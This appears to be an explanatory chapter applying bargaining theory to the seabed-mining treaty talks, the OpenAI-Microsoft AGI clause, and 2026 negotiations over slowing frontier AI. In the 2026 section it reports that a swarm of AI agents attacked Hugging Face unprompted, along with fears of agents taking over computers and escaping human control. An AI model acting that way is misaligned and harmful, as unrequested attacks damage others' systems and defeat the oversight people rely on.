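| Agreement that binds only if all sign | Fear of being the only party bound | Every party gets a veto |

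## Applying the steps to three real negotiations

In the 1970s, governments began a long negotiation over income from deep-seabed mining, which nobody had yet done commercially. OpenAI and Microsoft later argued over rights to a kind of AI that did not exist. In 2026, companies and governments began to discuss how fast anyone should build more powerful systems. In all three negotiations, the parties gave reasons that also served their interests, so their statements alone don't show who was objecting strategically.

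### Deep-seabed mining

Lumps of rock containing manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt lie on parts of the deep ocean floor, mostly outside any country's waters. In 1970 the UN General Assembly declared the seabed outside national waters the common heritage of mankind, without settling who could mine it or who would receive the income. More than 150 countries then negotiated these questions at the Third UN Conference on the Law of the Sea, along with rules on navigation, fishing and coastal waters.

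Developing countries wanted an international authority that would do the mining itself and share the proceeds. The industrial countries, whose companies had the technology, wanted an authority that only issued licences. Countries that already mined the same metals on land, such as Canada and Zambia, wanted limits on seabed production because it could lower their prices.

The negotiators found a compromise in the mid-1970s. A company applying for a licence would have to propose an area large enough for two mines of equal value. The authority would reserve one half for developing countries or for the Enterprise, its own mining business, and the company would mine the other. Since the company wouldn't know which half it would get, it had little to gain by misstating the value of either.

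Other parts of the package were harder for mining companies to accept. The convention would have required them to sell their technology to the Enterprise if the Enterprise could not buy it elsewhere, to pay $1 million a year before they produced anything, and to accept limits on output. A review conference would meet 15 years after commercial mining began, and amendments backed by three quarters of the members could eventually bind the rest.

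The conference adopted this text on 30 April 1982. *The Law of the Sea Treaty* (1982), published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, records 130 votes in favour, including France, Canada and Japan. The United States, Israel, Turkey and Venezuela voted against, and 17 countries abstained, including most of industrial Western Europe and the Eastern bloc.

President Ronald Reagan had set out six objectives in January and promised to support ratification if the convention met them. The first two, quoted in testimony held by the Reagan Library (1982), were that the treaty should not deter seabed mining and should guarantee qualified countries and companies access to the minerals. On 9 July, Reagan (1982) announced that the adopted text did not meet his objectives and that the United States would not sign. He objected to the compulsory sale of technology, to amendments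 that could bind the country without its approval, and to a voting system that he thought gave it too little influence.

The United States had a tolerable alternative to joining the convention. A 1980 law let it license its own companies to mine outside national waters. It could also claim most of the convention's navigation rights under customary international law, as The Heritage Foundation's *Law of the Sea Treaty No Better Today Than During Reagan Years* points out. But a company with only an American licence couldn't be sure that other countries would respect its claim, and so would find it harder to borrow money for a mine. The developing countries could fall back on a convention without the United States, but its seabed authority would lack American money and technology.

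Neither side lost much by waiting, since nobody was ready to mine. Reagan acknowledged that world demand did not yet justify mining. In the earlier war of attrition, a party that conceded could start collecting 40 a year at once, so delay was expensive. Suppose the income would start only after 20 years and the dispute cost each side 1 a year until then. At a discount rate of 0.10, the winner's extra 20 a year would be worth about 27 today instead of 200. Each side would at first concede at a rate of only 1/27, or about 0.04 a year, compared with 0.25 in the original example. The parties can therefore fight for a long time over a distant prize, even though it is worth less today, if fighting costs them almost nothing.

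#### Whether the American objection was strategic

American policy in 1982 looks like strategic disagreement. The government stated its terms, rejected an agreement that 130 countries had accepted, and tried to weaken the alternative. Reagan withheld the American contribution to the commission that was preparing the mining rules, arguing that the money would finance the parts of the treaty he had rejected.

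His diary entry of 29 June 1982, which The Heritage Foundation quotes, suggests otherwise. In it he recorded a decision not to sign "even without seabed mining provisions". If he meant this, no change to the mining terms would have persuaded him to sign, and he was refusing because he thought the whole convention worse than no agreement. He wrote the entry two months after the conference adopted the text, so it doesn't prove that his offer in January was insincere. He may have changed his mind after the American delegation failed to get the changes it wanted.

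Britain's objection is easier to judge, because other countries eventually fixed the problem it named. According to Hansard (1982), the record of the British Parliament, the government said in December 1982 that it could not ratify the convention unless the mining terms became satisfactory. Lord Cledwyn, speaking for the opposition, asked whether there was any substantial reason for this apart from American pressure. Britain joined in 1997, after the terms had changed. A sincere objector would have joined then, but so would a government that had been holding out for those terms.

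#### The 1994 agreement and what followed

The parties settled after nearly four years of consultations in the early 1990s. Commercial mining still looked distant, and many governments had lost their enthusiasm for publicly owned industry. The parties also faced a deadline, because the convention had enough ratifications to enter into force on 16 November 1994, but hardly any were from industrial countries.

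The new agreement met most of the American objections. The *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI of UNCLOS* (Centre for International Law, 2019) cancels the compulsory sale of technology, the limits on output and the $1 million annual fee. The Enterprise has to begin with joint ventures, and members no longer have to finance its first mine. Amendments from a review conference can't bind a country in the way Reagan had feared. The United States can claim a seat on the authority's council because it had the largest economy in 1994. Developing countries kept the principle of common heritage, the reserved sites and a claim to share in future payments.

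In the United Nations' *General Assembly Official Records* (1994), Australia's delegate predicted that the agreement would create the conditions for universal participation. Participation has come fairly close to universal, with 151 parties listed in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994). The United States signed under President Bill Clinton in July 1994 but is not a party, because the Senate has never approved the agreement.

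Reagan made the objections and Clinton's officials accepted the answer to them, but a minority of senators could still block the treaty, because ratification needs two thirds of the Senate. The other governments had satisfied negotiators who could not give the country's consent on their own. A negotiator who treated the United States as a single party might miss this and conclude that it had taken the concessions in bad faith.

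The American fallback has become important again. In April 2025, President Trump ordered officials to speed up mining permits under the 1980 law, including for areas outside national waters. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied within days through an American subsidiary, and China objected that the order violated international law. Governments had by then bargained for more than fifty years over claims they began to contest in the 1970s. Nobody had yet mined the international seabed commercially, and the authority's members had still not finished the rules for doing so.

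### The OpenAI-Microsoft clause on artificial general intelligence

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and received rights to use its technology. Those rights did not cover artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built AGI.

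OpenAI had a principled reason for this exclusion. A nonprofit controlled the company and had promised that AGI would benefit everyone, so it didn't want a commercial investor to have a claim on AGI. The clause also gave OpenAI strong leverage, because OpenAI could use it to end Microsoft's rights just as they became most valuable. TechRadar's *Microsoft says once AGI is declared by OpenAI it will be verified* describes Microsoft as uncomfortable with a partner that could end its access almost at will.

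The charter's definition is open to dispute because it has no rule for weighing different abilities. A system might write software better than any person and still be unable to run a laboratory. In December 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had also agreed on a financial test, under which OpenAI would reach AGI once its systems could generate about $100 billion in profit for its earliest investors. This test is easier to check than a claim about human abilities. Because OpenAI was losing money at the time, the test also delayed the point at which it would count as having reached AGI, which benefited Microsoft.

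An example with invented numbers shows why both companies could gain by rewriting the clause. Suppose Microsoft's rights after AGI are worth 100 to Microsoft, and ending them is worth 60 to OpenAI. Both expect a dispute in which OpenAI has a 30% chance of having its declaration upheld, and each would spend 5 on lawyers. Microsoft then expects to lose 30 + 5 = 35, and OpenAI expects to gain 18 − 5 = 13. Both would be better off if Microsoft paid OpenAI any amount between 13 and 35 to remove the clause. But if OpenAI put its own chance at 70% while Microsoft still put it at 30%, they could not agree, because OpenAI would want at least 42 − 5 = 37 and Microsoft would pay at most 35.

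By 2025 OpenAI also had a reason to hurry. It needed Microsoft's consent to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. SoftBank, a Japanese investor, could have cut a planned $40 billion investment round to $20 billion if OpenAI had not completed the change by the end of the year. Without a new deal, Microsoft would still have the existing contract, which gave it valuable rights but left it exposed to the AGI clause and barred it from pursuing AGI without OpenAI.

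#### The terms of October 2025

On 28 October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI announced a settlement. If OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, an independent panel of experts would now have to verify the claim. According to Microsoft (2025), its rights to OpenAI's models and products would last through 2032 and cover models built after AGI, subject to safety guardrails. Microsoft would hold about 27% of the new corporation, a stake worth roughly $135 billion. Its previous stake was 32.5%, not counting the effect of OpenAI's recent funding rounds.

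OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* adds that Microsoft could now pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, it would have to stay within computing limits, which the companies set well above the size of current training systems.

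The settlement kept the definition but made it less important. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. The companies would share revenue until the panel verified AGI, although they spread the payments over a longer period. Microsoft's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to software developers through its cloud would also end with AGI. OpenAI could still gain from an early finding and Microsoft from a late one, so both had reason to care who sat on the panel.

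They could also dispute what counts as a research method. The computing researcher Glenn Lockwood noted that the announcement excludes model weights and architectures from this category but doesn't make clear how the two kinds of rights are treated. Even after a panel judges whether a system meets a definition, the parties can still argue about what follows from that judgement if the contract is ambiguous.

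There is little public evidence about either company's motives. In a February 2025 interview, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed self-declared AGI milestones as benchmark hacking. He had a good argument, since researchers have no agreed test for AGI, but Microsoft also had billions of dollars at stake. OpenAI did not declare AGI before the settlement. It may have been keeping the clause as leverage, or it may have thought that it hadn't built AGI. Neither company has published minutes or drafts of the kind historians use to study arms talks, so outsiders can tell what each stood to gain but not whether either was bluffing.

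### The 2026 proposals to slow frontier AI

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, without being asked to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over computers across the internet.

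He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, with government help where the law would otherwise prevent them from coordinating.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify compliance.

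Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. The other two steps need an agreement, because a company that slows down alone may fall behind. Amodei argued that in a coordinated slowdown, developers would keep their commercial advantage and the United States would keep its lead. That makes the plan attractive to whoever is ahead. A company in fifth place, or the Chinese government, could share his fear of dangerous agents and still object to rules that preserved the current order.

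#### What the companies offered

Accepting outside evaluators is a burden tied to Amodei's stated concern, so it is better evidence of his sincerity than a speech. His concern also predates the attack on Hugging Face. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, Amodei compared political institutions to a tree that takes a full day to say hello. But evaluators are probably less of a burden for a company that already invests heavily in safety than for its rivals, and they were the least restrictive part of his plan.

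His commercial interests are mixed. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also supports limiting China's access to chips and stopping rivals from copying frontier models, both of which would protect Anthropic's position. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed draft papers for a public share offering. A reputation for caution might help it sell shares, but promising to develop its products more slowly might not.

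Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to control the pace of frontier AI development and promised to accept evaluators on the same terms. Elon Musk of xAI replied that "Dario is right". Outlook India observes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Neither committed his company to a limit on its speed, which would require bargaining over who slows down and by how much. They may have had reasons other than tactics for leaving this out. Rival companies that agree to restrict development may break competition law, as Amodei acknowledged, and they could not easily tell whether the others were complying.

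#### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump presented a one-page accord on what he calls super intelligence. Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it. *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), in the conservative Western Journal, quotes the text at length. Each company promises to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. Each also promises to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator and to put an independent committee of its board in charge of oversight.

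The companies can't sue each other over these promises, and the government can't enforce them. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting but did not sign. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta welcomed the accord as a significant positive step and a starting point for industry standards.

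The accord resembles the first step of Amodei's plan but does not limit the pace of development. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised its message as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". Rivals could sign on the same day because the text gave none of them an advantage and let each choose its own auditor. They may also have hoped to head off stricter laws, although the text says it may make sense to turn the measures into law later. A company would have signed whether it sincerely believed in audits or wanted to avoid regulation.

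The signatories have since added dates. After a meeting at the White House on 3 December, they agreed to set up their internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They promised minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by the same day. Outsiders can use these dates to see whether a company has missed a promise, but not to judge whether an auditor is independent or a standard is demanding.

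In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) moved from voluntary promises to legislation. He proposed a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and embedded evaluators, and would limit both the overall pace of development and the speed at which AI improves itself. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by then. Under such a law, a company would no longer have to fear that its American rivals would keep going if it slowed down. Amodei still rejected a complete pause, because he thought it infeasible and feared that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first.

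### The talks between the United States and China

Trump and Xi agreed in Washington in late September to start regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI, and planned the first round for November. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the dialogue was part of an eight-point package that also included the channel for AI incidents. At the same summit, the leaders agreed to $30 billion of reciprocal tariff reductions.

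The name of the technology also came up. Trump said that Xi liked the term "super intelligence". He then signed an order to replace "artificial intelligence" with that term, as The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes. China's foreign ministry replied that it respected the American wording but kept using its own. The ministry could be polite about the difference because the choice of words gave nobody any rights, unlike the definition of AGI in OpenAI's contract.

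The agenda focused on dangers that both governments have reason to fear. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that future talks could cover AI agents that escape human control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In a speech on 10 November, he added that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) also reports that he warned they should have "no illusions" about their differences.

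Some of the delay in this work comes from practical tasks rather than bargaining. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at a consulting firm, told VOA that each government would first need to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to decide which incidents were serious enough to pass on, and how to protect sensitive information. These steps would take time even if the governments fully trusted each other.

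#### The dispute over chips

On chips, any gain for China may reduce the American lead. The export rule of 16 November requires licences to ship advanced American chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, and that Trump suggested selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced.

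That suggestion is useful evidence of motive, because it ties the restriction to the American lead instead of to a fixed level of danger. It isn't conclusive, because a government concerned only with security could take the same position. Chips that are dangerous in the wrong hands today may be less dangerous in three years if defences have improved.

In Shenzhen, Trump rejected global regulation of AI, saying he did not want to destroy the technology's enormous potential. Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* reports that in the same speech he described AI as almost entirely good, with some bad elements that needed very careful management. The benefits are real, and a badly designed global rule could delay them, but his position also suits the United States, which is ahead in AI.

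Xi called for coordination on AI safety, including keeping the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China also wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI. Its argument is fair, since most countries will live with the consequences of AI and have no seat in talks between two governments. But a UN process would also make it harder for the United States to set the rules alone, which China would welcome whatever it thought about fairness.

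Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Bessent announced the Shenzhen understanding on military AI and said in the same interview that the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, consultant George Chen expected the governments to pursue farm trade first because it was easier than AI or chips.

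The public record doesn't show that either side is disagreeing strategically. Trump may really prefer having no global rules to any rules China would accept, in which case he isn't holding out for better terms. China may want safety rules and more chips for separate reasons. The two governments could find out by making offers that separate these motives. China could propose a verified limit on dangerous systems that left the chip controls alone, and the United States could say what protection for its lead would make such a limit acceptable. Neither government is known to have made such an offer, and the dispute was unresolved as of early December.

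### How well bargaining theory fits

The parties' fallbacks explain much of what happened in all three cases. The United States could reject the seabed convention because it had its own mining law and kept its navigation rights. OpenAI would have lost part of a large investment if it had not settled in time. In 2026, the United States had less reason than its rivals to accept limits, as we would expect of a country that thinks it is winning.

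The theory also explains which AI measures came first. Companies quickly accepted audits, and the two governments quickly accepted an incident channel, because these measures didn't change who was ahead in the race. Limits on speed and on access to chips would change that, and nobody has agreed to them. But these limits are also harder to verify and to fit into existing law, so the same pattern could have appeared even if nobody was holding out.

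A war of attrition describes the long seabed dispute fairly well but not its outcome, since the United States obtained most of the changes it asked for and still did not join. The model leaves out the Senate and the possibility that governments change their minds about public ownership. The AI talks also began partly because the Hugging Face attack changed what Amodei believed about the danger, and a model in which the parties argue only over shares would not include that change in belief.

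Theory was least useful for identifying motives. In the seabed case, the best evidence was a line in a private diary, and even that can be read in more than one way. No comparable document is public for the other two disputes.

| | Deep seabed | OpenAI and Microsoft | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future resource | Income from minerals and control of mining | Rights to AGI and the revenue from it | The lead in AI and the power it brings |
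| Fallbacks | National licences for the United States, and a weaker authority for developing countries | The old contract for Microsoft, and a delayed restructuring and less investment for OpenAI | Continued racing, which favours whoever is ahead |
| Main objection and stated ground | The United States said the terms would deter mining and give it too little influence | Microsoft objected to AGI milestones that a company declares for itself | Trump said global rules would destroy AI's potential, while China opposed chip controls |
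| Cause that the record supports | Mixed: hard bargaining, but also sincere rejection and domestic politics | Conflicting interests in a vague clause, with no proof of bluffing | Conflicting interests, problems of law and verification, and possibly a sincere preference for no global rules |
| What ended the dispute | The 1994 agreement, which the United States never ratified | The October 2025 terms, with an expert panel and fixed dates | Partial measures only |
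| What bargaining theory explained | Why delay was cheap and refusal possible | Why both gained by rewriting the clause | Why audits and an incident channel came before limits |
| What it did not explain | Why the United States stayed out after winning concessions | Whether either side's stated view was sincere | How new evidence of danger changed positions |
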